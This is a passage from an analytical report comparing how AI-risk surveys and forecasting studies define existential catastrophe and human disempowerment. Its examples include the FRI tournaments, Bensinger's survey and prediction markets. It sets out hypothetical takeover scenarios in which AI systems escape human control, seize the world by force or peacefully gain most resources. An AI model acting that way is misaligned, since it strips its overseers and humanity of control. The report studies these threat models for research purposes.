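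The critic's objection is a good reason not to treat 25% as the view of the whole field, but it does not weaken the evidence from the comments. The people who wrote them did not share a vocabulary, even though people who move in the same circles and read the same memos should be more likely than most to do so.

### Asking about lost value instead

Two surveys published in 2021 took the value-based approach. For the first, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Rob Bensinger (2021) wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI and got 44 replies. The recipients included staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, several research institutes and the funder Open Philanthropy. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about AI.

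Respondents estimated how likely each of two causes was to make the future's value "drastically less than it could have been".

| Reason for the loss of value | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research" | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | about 40% | 30% |

Neither question mentions power or control. For the first, Bensinger explained that "could have been" referred to a world much like ours that put a huge effort into safety, for instance by having ten thousand top researchers work on it for what would feel to them like 200 years. It did not refer to a world in which God handed over a perfect program. The second question had no such benchmark, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare.

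The second question handles rule by a few people badly. If the owners of an obedient AI use it to subjugate everyone else, the AI is doing what its deployers wanted, so the outcome doesn't count, however much value it destroys. One respondent pointed out that deployers might want things that make the future worse, in which case AI systems that disobey could make it better. This person took the question to be about AI systems that are systematically bad for the future and answered 56%. They said their answer to a literal reading would be about 38%.

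Others also said how much their answers depended on how they read the question. One gave 50% on a broad reading that included futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, and thought a narrow reading would lower it to around 15%. Another answered 96%, assuming that even careless deployers don't really intend to kill everyone, and said it might be 85% if such a disaster didn't count as unintended. These shifts of 11 to 35 points are not typical, because people whose answers didn't depend on the reading had less reason to write in. They are still unusually direct evidence, because each compares two answers to the same question from one person with the same beliefs.

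The first question differs on rule by a few people, which counts if more research could have prevented it. One respondent answered 10% to the first question and 5% to the second, partly on the grounds that a truly massive research effort might also produce ways to resist authoritarianism.

### Catastrophes that better decisions about AI would have avoided

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of the 135 they contacted replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They used Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, and attributed a catastrophe to AI if it "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise". This definition covered catastrophes that AI causes directly and those in which it is a necessary contributing factor. It also covered cases where humanity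 survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

The median probability of such a catastrophe at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The median for the next 50 years was 5%. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

Clarke and colleagues ran the survey mainly to find out which catastrophes these people had in mind. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and an "other" category.

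- In "Superintelligence", a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains "very little of what we value".
- Two scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future". In the other, AIs that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence.
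- In "war", developments in AI lead to a conflict between humans that would not otherwise have become a catastrophe.
- In "misuse", people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war.

The five scenarios each had a median between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

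Assuming an AI catastrophe occurs, the median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. Someone who gave that answer and the median 10% for any AI catastrophe would put 5% on misaligned AI taking control and 5% on all other AI catastrophes. A question about humans losing control to AI could miss much of the second 5%, because people start the wars and commit the misuse in those other scenarios.

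The survey's definition is based on value, but the two scenarios from Christiano's essay are about influence. Strictly, a loss of "some influence" was relevant only if humanity also lost most of its potential, because respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe had occurred. But someone reading quickly could easily conclude that permanently losing some influence is itself a catastrophe. And someone who regarded benevolent AI rule as a catastrophe would have had to put it under "other", because the AI has the wrong goals in all three AI takeover scenarios.

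### Why the two surveys gave different numbers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's definition is much broader than Bensinger's second question, since it includes war and misuse as well as AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. Their respondents still gave lower probabilities than Bensinger's, with a median of 10% against 30% and a mean of 23% against 40%, even though a broader definition should lead to higher ones.

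AI Impacts' results contain a similar anomaly, but AI Impacts assigned its questions at random within one survey, whereas these respondents came from different groups. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, a post in which Bensinger invited readers to guess the results, gives a mean answer to the second question of 80% for MIRI staff, and a mean of 27.8% and a median of 26% for people who named another employer. The MIRI staff's pessimism could account for most of the gap between the two means, but little of the gap between the medians.

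The answer formats may account for some of the rest, because a list with many low options can make low answers seem normal to respondents. Bensinger's respondents typed in a number, while the others chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%.

Clarke suggested that the wording might also have contributed. "Drastically less than it could have been" was supposed to mean roughly the same as "existential catastrophe", but it sounds more likely to happen, and some people may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition. If so, the results of a question that leaves out the word "disempowerment" may still not be comparable with those of another value-based survey.

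### How the value-based questions sort the test outcomes

| Outcome | Bensinger: too little safety research | Bensinger: AI not doing what deployers intended | Clarke and colleagues: catastrophe avoidable by handling AI differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Benevolent AI rule without consent | Does not count, unless self-government is a large part of what matters | Does not count, with the same exception | Does not count, with the same exception |
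| 4. Chosen handover | Does not count, with the same exception, and then only if more research would have prevented it | Does not count, unless "wanted" means wanted on reflection | Does not count, unless the future still falls drastically short |
| 5. Rule by a few people through obedient AI | Depends on what the rulers value and whether research would have stopped them | Does not count, since the AI does as its deployers intend | Counts if the rulers waste most of the future's potential |

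The exception for self-government may be important in this field. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserts that many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, would call disempowerment by AI an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly, on the grounds that humanity's potential would be drastically and permanently curtailed. That reason fits test outcome 2, in which the survivors of a misaligned takeover live comfortably but the AI spends nearly all the world's resources on things that nobody values. It fits benevolent AI rule less well, because a benevolent ruler would spend those resources on things that people value. The claim is therefore weak evidence that longtermists object to benevolent AI rule as such.

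Whether a chosen handover counts depends largely on whose judgment of value is used. One of Bensinger's respondents asked whether what deployers "wanted" refers to their present values or to the values they would have after reflection. If it means the latter, a handover that people chose eagerly but would have rejected on reflection could count. A forecaster who commented on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* also didn't treat people's satisfaction as decisive, and included among examples of existential catastrophe people misusing an aligned AI "in ways most humans are happy with but that are still morally horrible".

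Another respondent described a darker version of benevolent AI rule. Human preferences might be so incoherent that any AI could only mold them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. The people in that world would be content, but they might have hated it if their thinking had developed slightly differently. The respondent included this possibility in a 50% answer to the second question, but doubted that it was a central example of a drastic loss of value.

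### "Less than it could have been"

Comparing a future with what was possible also creates ambiguity, because a wonderful future can still fall far short. One person who answered 20% to both of Bensinger's questions found the wording confusing for this reason. It could describe a world that AI destroys, or one that is far better than today's but could have been drastically better still. The respondent tried to choose a number in between, and said their answer would be lower if only the first kind of world counted and higher if the second did too.

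How large a loss counts as "drastic" also matters. In the discussion of the results, Bensinger said that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. In Ord's view, an existential catastrophe destroys most of our potential and leaves very little. The welfare-minded forecaster from the discussion of Greaves's formula values benevolent AI rule at 90 when the future's expected value is 100. If a 10% loss is enough, benevolent AI rule is a catastrophe even for this person, but by Ord's standard it is far from one. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he expected AI failures to destroy nearly everything of value, which would make the exact figure irrelevant. He later agreed that a number would have been better.

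The definition in the other survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, also covers harm from having too little AI. In the survey's LessWrong discussion, a reader imagined that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) by 2050, and that a nuclear war then destroys civilization. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, this counts under the definition as an existential catastrophe due to AI. The survey's creators replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions, and that they didn't know whether respondents had understood it that way. Another reader objected that a single probability covering both too much and too little AI doesn't help anyone decide what to do, since one problem calls for less AI and the other for more. The creators answered that they had wanted to learn what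 might go wrong, and that in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI.

Someone who favors benevolent AI rule could therefore give opposite answers to the two questions. Suppose a respondent thinks the future would be worth 90 under a benevolent AI and only 40 if people stay in charge, and is certain that people will stay in charge. This respondent would answer 0% when asked about human disempowerment on the control-based reading, but could answer 100% when asked whether humanity will use AI so poorly that it falls drastically short of its potential, because by keeping control humanity would lose more than half of the value it could have had.

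## Forecasting studies that replace disempowerment with measurable events

Vague words such as "drastic" and "severe" make survey answers hard to interpret, and they would cause even more trouble in a forecasting study, because forecasting questions come with resolution criteria, which are rules for later settling a question as yes or no. Superforecasters are generalists who built strong records on short-term questions with such criteria. A researcher writing criteria for "permanent human disempowerment" would have to decide whether rule by a kind AI counts, and would need some way to observe that its rule is permanent.

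Exact criteria are useful even for a question about human extinction, which nobody would be alive to resolve as "yes." This is because forecasting studies compare groups of people, and readers can learn little about AI from a gap between two groups' forecasts unless both groups had the same event in mind.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger is research director, asked forecasters about AI catastrophes in two studies in 2022 and 2023. The studies' main proxies were deaths, population and economic output, none of which shows who is in charge.

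### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts specialized in a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war, and others in existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and debated them in teams, and the organizers gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organizers scored participants on long-range questions by how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Exact questions also help with this kind of scoring, because it is hard to predict people's answers without knowing which event they have in mind.

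On the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), Karger says the team split existential catastrophe into two types. "Catastrophic risk" was the chance that at least 10% of the world's population would die within five years. "Extinction risk" was the chance of human extinction, defined by the organizers as a population below 5,000.

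| Event caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger recalls the medians for AI extinction in the interview as 6% and 1%, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. The participants' track records don't show which side is right. FRI's follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had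 resolved by mid-2025.

The tournament counts an AI takeover as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survive it, and as a catastrophe only if it kills a tenth of humanity within five years. The definitions don't mention power, so a takeover that kills nobody counts as neither. The same goes for permanent rule by a few people through obedient AI. But an AI-designed pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors soon recovered and went on governing themselves.

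The organizers probably left out broader existential risk because deaths are easier to define than lost potential. Forecasts of existential catastrophe would not necessarily have fallen between those for extinction and those for catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity. For example, someone who expects AI systems to take over peacefully might give permanent disempowerment a 50% chance and mass death a 2% chance.

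### The 2023 definition of existential catastrophe

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a follow-up as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version followed in 2025. The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

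The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as any of the following:

- humanity goes extinct;
- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, starting before 2100;
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

FRI's definition has criteria for two of the bad futures on Ord's list, extinction and the loss of civilization. It has none for dystopia, which is also on the list and would include a misaligned takeover that leaves survivors.

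The omission was deliberate. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is a forum post that summarizes the study. Josh Rosenberg (username Jhrosenberg) wrote in reply to readers' questions there that the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition. After interviewing experts and revising several times, they still had no satisfying criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia", and they had even more trouble defining the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

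The detailed rules define some terms that most surveys leave undefined. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This rule covers much more than AI escaping human control. One skeptic, discussing a related question with the same rule, thought that it would probably include a nuclear war that began because AI had shifted the balance of power.

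If all humans choose to become digital beings, the rules don't count this as a catastrophe, even though no biological humans are left. This is the only case where consent matters. The rules don't mention people who choose to hand over power but keep their bodies, and no exception is needed for them because they would still be alive and presumably prosperous.

Even these criteria left some room for interpretation. One skeptic initially focused on the million-year duration, and only later noticed that the definition could cover a disaster this century that made extinction in 2120 or 2220 nearly certain. The skeptic then calculated that world output below $1 trillion would be more than 99% lower than today's, which suggested that at least 85% of people had died and the rest had suffered "near total economic disempowerment". Partly for these reasons, the skeptic raised an initial forecast of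 0.1% and later cut it from 0.3% to 0.2%. The output threshold therefore covers disempowerment only when it leaves people desperately poor.

FRI's definition of existential catastrophe lists no exclusion for what AI systems produce for themselves. As one participant pointed out, the rules for a separate FRI question about rapid economic growth did exclude "production by AI not under the control of humans". If the catastrophe definition did the same, a takeover could count as an economic collapse even while every factory was running at full speed. Benevolent AI rule could count too, because the AI running the factories would not be under human control. The exclusion could thus turn a measure of poverty into something close to a definition based on human control.

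### What the forecasts show

| Event by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humans within five years | 32% | 1% |

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the 20% and 0.12% figures don't represent the views of experts or superforecasters in general. Final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned participants and from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics.

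Rosenberg and colleagues asked about 60% of humans dying to check whether the definition of existential catastrophe was too strict. They wanted to know if the groups mainly disagreed about whether a few people would survive an AI disaster. The ratio of the concerned group's median to the skeptics' fell from about 170 for existential catastrophe to 32 for mass death, but the gap between the medians grew from about 20 percentage points to 31. They reasonably conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

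The check doesn't show whether deaths were the right thing to ask about. Both questions leave out takeovers that kill few people, so a large disagreement about such takeovers could have gone unnoticed.

The definition also influenced what participants argued about. One of the main disputes was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The skeptics' forecasts may have been low partly because people in remote places would be hard to reach. That difficulty is a good reason to doubt extinction, but it has no bearing on whether humans will keep control, because an AI can rule the world without reaching everyone.

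Participants spent much of their time looking for short-term events that would change their forecasts, and considered some ideas from FRI's conditional-trees study of AI experts. They judged each event by how much it would change the probability of existential catastrophe, as FRI defined it. Evidence that people were losing control would have mattered by this measure only if it also changed how likely extinction or collapse seemed.

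Because of the study's definition, one concerned participant's forecast fell even though they had not become more hopeful that humans would stay in charge. They cut their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out, for example because an AI preserves people for the sake of trade with distant aliens. They now put 10% on a takeover without extinction, so they had moved 10 points from an outcome that the study counted to one that it mostly didn't. The concerned group's eleven forecasts fell by a total of 55 points during the project, and this person's change accounts for almost a fifth of that apparent growth in optimism.

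### When AI displaces humans

Some participants and early readers told FRI that their main worry was AI takeover, not mass death or the collapse of civilization. So FRI added a question asking when, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet this description, AI must be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023.

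The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues interpret as giving displacement less than a 50% chance of ever happening.

The gap of 405 years is surprising because the groups agreed about an earlier milestone. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics argued that AI might not gain power soon afterwards because some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and societies might decide not to deploy the most capable systems widely. Some also expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which doesn't fit neatly into FRI's questions.

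This wording is based on control, so benevolent AI rule clearly meets it. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants would not necessarily regard displacement as bad, and some participants told them so. In the forum discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether displacement included cases where people defer to AI advisers that represent their best interests, slowly turn themselves into artificial intelligences, or carefully choose aligned AIs to control their resources after them. Rosenberg called the question "highly imperfect". He agreed that it allowed for good outcomes in which humans choose to defer to AI, and wrote that it was ambiguous about humans merging with AI. He still thought it revealed a major difference in how the groups expect the future to go, even if it is hard to know how good or bad displacement would be.

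That seems right, and comparing it with the main question reveals a little more. Suppose a participant gave the concerned group's median answer to both questions. This person thinks that displacement by 2045 is at least as likely as not, and gives existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance. Then

P(displacement without catastrophe) ≥ P(displacement) − P(catastrophe) ≥ 50% − 20% = 30%

Such a participant must give at least a 30% chance to AI displacing humans without causing what FRI calls an existential catastrophe. The two answers alone don't show how much of that probability comes from benevolent AI rule, handovers that humans chose, or misaligned takeovers with many survivors.

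### Takeovers in which the economy booms

Greenblatt's more serious objection was to FRI's definition of existential catastrophe. He estimated that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He argued that in a typical takeover, advanced AI would make the economy grow enormously and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive, so neither output nor population would fall below FRI's thresholds.

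He described five scenarios that the definition misses but that he would call existential catastrophes. In one, AI systems escape human control and seize the world by force, killing hundreds of millions or even billions of people. They keep nearly all the world's resources but leave the survivors a tiny share, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, out of slight kindness or for strategic reasons. Because the AIs' economy is so vast, even that share could support a huge population of digital people. World output rises quickly, and there are never fewer than a million humans. FRI's question about 60% of humans dying would include this scenario if the violence killed enough people, but its main question would not.

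Another scenario involves no violence. AI systems gain some power and negotiate for legal rights. They then compete peacefully in the economy, respecting ordinary property rights but not humanity's claim to own space. Through their work, they eventually acquire most of the world's power and resources. They never find it worthwhile to kill anyone, so the scenario doesn't count under either the main question or the check on mass death. The result resembles Bales's case in which humans keep a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy.

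Greenblatt acknowledges that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful scenario is, since everyone alive could have a full life and reasonable resources, but he counts it as an existential catastrophe because of humanity's long-run potential. His objection is therefore closer to a value-based view than it may first appear. In all five scenarios, humans lose control and most of the universe's resources go to AIs that don't represent the interests of the humans previously in power. Greenblatt counts chosen successors as human even if they aren't biological, so he doesn't consider a handover to AIs that share people's values a loss to humanity.

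He added that other AI catastrophes, such as permanent totalitarian rule, probably wouldn't cause economic collapse or a tiny population either. If he is right, FRI's definition would also miss the worst forms of rule by a few people.

Greenblatt expects FRI's definition of existential catastrophe to cover about 25% of the risk from AI takeover, so someone who agrees with him and gives such a catastrophe a 10% chance would put the total risk at about 40%. Multiplying the concerned group's 20% by four would be a mistake, though, because the group seemed to disagree with him. Greenblatt noticed this from its median of 32% for more than 60% of humans dying. The participant who moved 10 points to takeover without extinction clearly disagreed. This person put 55% on existential catastrophe and 10% on those other takeovers, and so thought the definition covered about 85% of the danger.

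In reply, Rosenberg told Greenblatt about the team's failed attempt to write criteria for dystopia and lost potential. He maintained that the definition seemed to have captured much of the risk for the concerned participants. The high forecasts only partly support this, because FRI never asked the group for the total probability of a bad takeover, so there is no total to compare the 20% with. Rosenberg agreed that future questions should try to measure AI control of resources and power, and Greenblatt suggested criteria that also covered whether the AIs were intended successors.

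The table shows how FRI's questions sort the test outcomes other than extinction.

| Outcome | AI causes an existential catastrophe | AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humans within five years | AI displaces humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Misaligned takeover with human survivors | Counts only if population or output stays below the threshold for a million years | Counts only if the takeover kills that many | Counts |
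| 3. Benevolent AI rule without consent | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| 4. Chosen handover | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| 5. Rule by a few people through obedient AI | Counts only if population or output stays below the threshold for a million years | Counts only if the rulers kill that many | Probably does not count, since some humans still decide what happens |

The main question leaves out most bad forms of disempowerment, while the displacement question includes benevolent AI rule. Subtracting one forecast from the other doesn't isolate the bad cases, because the difference includes both futures that people would dread and futures that some would welcome.

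### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of outcomes, and here the groups came closer together. Participants divided their probability for 2100 among eleven possibilities, assuming that nothing other than AI causes extinction first. Six of the possibilities formed a cluster of bad outcomes:

- three kinds of extinction, in which humans use AI to cause it, AI causes it intentionally, or it happens without anyone intending it;
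- a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level because of AI;
- median well-being below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm, for instance by creating a global surveillance state;
- median well-being below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI that humans did not direct to cause harm.

FRI then asked for the probability that any of these would happen in each of three periods, and that none would happen in the next thousand years.

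| Period | Concerned median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The 40% and 30% that Rosenberg and colleagues report for the thousand years come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics, because medians, unlike one person's probabilities, don't have to add up. Either way, the two groups' totals are far closer to each other than 20% is to 0.12%. Karger said in the interview that both groups are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about when it will become dangerous.

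Some of the convergence comes from the extra time and some from the wider range of outcomes. The skeptics' forecast for this wider range by 2100 was 7.6%, more than 60 times their forecast for existential catastrophe by the same date. Their median forecast for people using AI to make life miserable was 4%, twice the concerned group's 2%. The skeptics looked almost unworried on the main question partly because it left out the outcomes that worried them most.

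The well-being items move towards a value-based wording, but they rely on the judgment of the people living under each arrangement. FRI measured well-being as in the World Happiness Report, where people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, and used the median country's score, which was about 5.7 in 2020–2022. If an AI took nearly everything but kept the survivors comfortable, or shaped their preferences until they were content, their ratings could be higher than today's. The concerned group's most likely outcome for 2100 was a future with powerful AI and a median rating above 8, which they gave a median probability of 38%. That outcome could include human self-government, benevolent AI rule, a chosen handover, or a misaligned takeover with happy survivors.

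Nothing in the cluster depends on who holds power. Benevolent AI rule would count only if the population halved, which could conceivably happen over a thousand years if AI made life so pleasant in other ways that people had few children. The groups' partial agreement is therefore about death and misery, and they may still disagree about control.

Both groups' answers on displacement suggest that they nevertheless see a substantial chance of it happening without those harms. The skeptics' median date for displacement is 2450, well before the thousand-year period ends in 3023. A participant who gave the skeptics' median answers would therefore put displacement by 3023 at 50% or more and the cluster of bad outcomes at 30%. That leaves at least 20% for futures in which AI displaces humans and none of the bad outcomes happens. The same calculation with the concerned group's answers gives at least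 10%.

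## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Public platforms let anyone forecast an AI catastrophe. On Metaculus, users state probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold, they trade shares using a play currency called mana. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.34 implies a 34% chance. On both sites, someone must eventually decide what happened, so question writers define events more exactly than most survey writers do.

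### How a question is settled

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract in which forecasters agree to be scored according to the written text. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they can also resolve a yes-or-no question as "ambiguous" or "annulled", in which case nobody gets a score. They call a question ambiguous when they can't establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict. They annul it when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or when one of the question's assumptions turns out to be false.

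Suppose a question asked whether AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2050, without defining its terms, and a benevolent AI openly took power in 2045. Everyone would know who was in charge, so the problem would be the question's wording, and the administrators would probably annul it. If ministers instead signed whatever laws their AI advisers drafted, it might be unclear who was governing, and resolving the question as "ambiguous" would fit better.

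Metaculus warns that when two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts will be less informative. The two forecasters at the start of this report, who answered 35% and 5%, are in that position. Metaculus therefore prefers countable events. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking for the country's score in a named report on political freedom instead. Under the rules in *Question Writing*, Metaculus also rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough. Questions about deaths or frozen bank accounts meet these standards more easily than questions about humanity losing control over its future.

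Manifold has looser rules for resolving markets. The person who creates a market usually resolves it, and can cancel it as "N/A" or settle it at a probability. A comment on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends settling at a probability when an event partly happened, such as one that "counts as 75% YES". A creator could therefore settle a disempowerment market at 50% if AI ruled benevolently.

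Exact criteria create a different problem, because someone can foresee an event and still lose on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses such losses and quotes the rules of a market on whether Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would be "out of power". The rules had to specify that resignation and detention would count, even though the question concerned one man in a public office.

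### Why a correct "yes" on extinction earns nothing

Someone who correctly predicts human extinction won't be around to collect any points. To see how this affects the incentives, suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p, and thinks that if it happens, there is a chance r that someone will record the "yes" and the forecaster will get the score. Metaculus scores are logarithmic. If an unrecorded "yes" earns nothing, the forecast q that maximizes the expected score is

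q = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

For an ordinary event, r is 1 and q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The best forecast for extinction is 0% whatever they believe, because r is 0.

Markets have the same problem. Buying "yes" on extinction makes sense only for traders who hope to sell at a higher price before it happens. The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck, in *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, points out that "no" isn't attractive either, because the mana could earn more elsewhere. If "yes" on extinction by 2100 trades at 5%, a "no" share costs 0.95 mana and pays 1 mana in about 74 years, a return of roughly 0.07% a year. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price that is too low or too high. A reply to Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets on Manifold, describes them as "mana-weighted polls".

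The main advantage of forecasting platforms over surveys is that they reward accuracy, but that advantage disappears for questions about extinction. Many people presumably answer those questions honestly anyway.

### "Administrative disempowerment" before 2030

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an FRI study that looked for early signs of extinction from AI, includes a question about an "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030. If this happened, people would still be around to settle the question.

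The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned these events into forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their forecast of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen.

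One expert suggested a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over their own destiny in an important administrative domain, for example by blacklisting them. The expert added that the event should cause significant harm and draw an inadequate response. The final question requires only one of five events to occur before 2030.

| What AI systems restrict | How many people or how much money | For how long | Comparison given by FRI |
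|---|---|---|---|
| Access to financial assets | At least 1% of a country's population, or assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year or more | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Voting in a national election, including by throwing out votes | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of felony convictions |
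| Movement, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports and driving licenses | More than 3% of a country's residents | At least 3 months | 81,000 people in the US were on the No Fly List in 2016 |
| The internet, or legal parts or functions of it | More than 10% of a country's population | At least 3 months | None |
| Certain types or areas of housing or employment, through legal restrictions | More than 5% of a country's citizens | At least a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

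The superforecasters found this question unusually informative. On average, they expected the answer to give them 3.55% of the information they would get from learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular platform questions that McCaslin and colleagues tested. One question from the interviews, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people responding ineffectually, scored higher, at 6.34%.

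The 3.55% measures how much eight people would learn about extinction from the event. It doesn't show that they would consider the event itself a loss of human control, and often the event wouldn't be one.

The question can resolve "yes" even if no AI has taken power. For example, the parliament of a country of 60 million people could let the tax authority use AI to freeze the accounts of suspected tax evaders. If the AI did just what officials told it to and 600,000 people lost access to their savings for a year, that would be 1% of the population, enough for a "yes". But parliament would have chosen the policy, courts could overturn it, and the next government could switch the system off.

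The study's wording for frozen assets specifies AI "deployed or contracted by an entity in that country". Read strictly, this includes software under the tax authority's control but excludes an AI that has escaped everyone's control and freezes the same accounts from abroad. The Manifold version omits this condition.

Current conditions may also be closer to the thresholds than they seem. The 800,000 frozen accounts in FRI's comparison equal more than 1% of the UK's population, though some people have several accounts and many of the freezes may have lasted less than a year. The criteria also don't specify how much of the decision the AI has to make. If software flags an account and a bank clerk approves the freeze, forecasters have to guess whether that counts.

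The question could easily resolve "no" under benevolent AI rule, because an AI could run an entire government without blocking anyone's access to money, travel, the internet, housing or work. If it abolished elections, even the voting criterion might not apply, because there would be no national election to exclude people from.

A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* objected that the criteria are far from what most people would understand by the title. To the commenter, the title sounded more like "the AI completely taking over a national government", perhaps through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force. This is a fair complaint about the title, but the expert hadn't suggested a takeover of government either. The bigger loss is that the final criteria don't require significant harm or an inadequate response. FRI's question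 writers may have dropped these conditions because they made the answer too predictable, a reason they sometimes had for removing elements. Without them, the question includes policies that voters support and can reverse.

In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' page for the same question was 7.9%, from 16 forecasters. In December 2025, the price on Manifold was 34%, but only five people had traded. Neither number is a probability that humans will lose control to AI. The gap between them is weak evidence of what either group expected, because so few people took part and the figures are eleven months apart.

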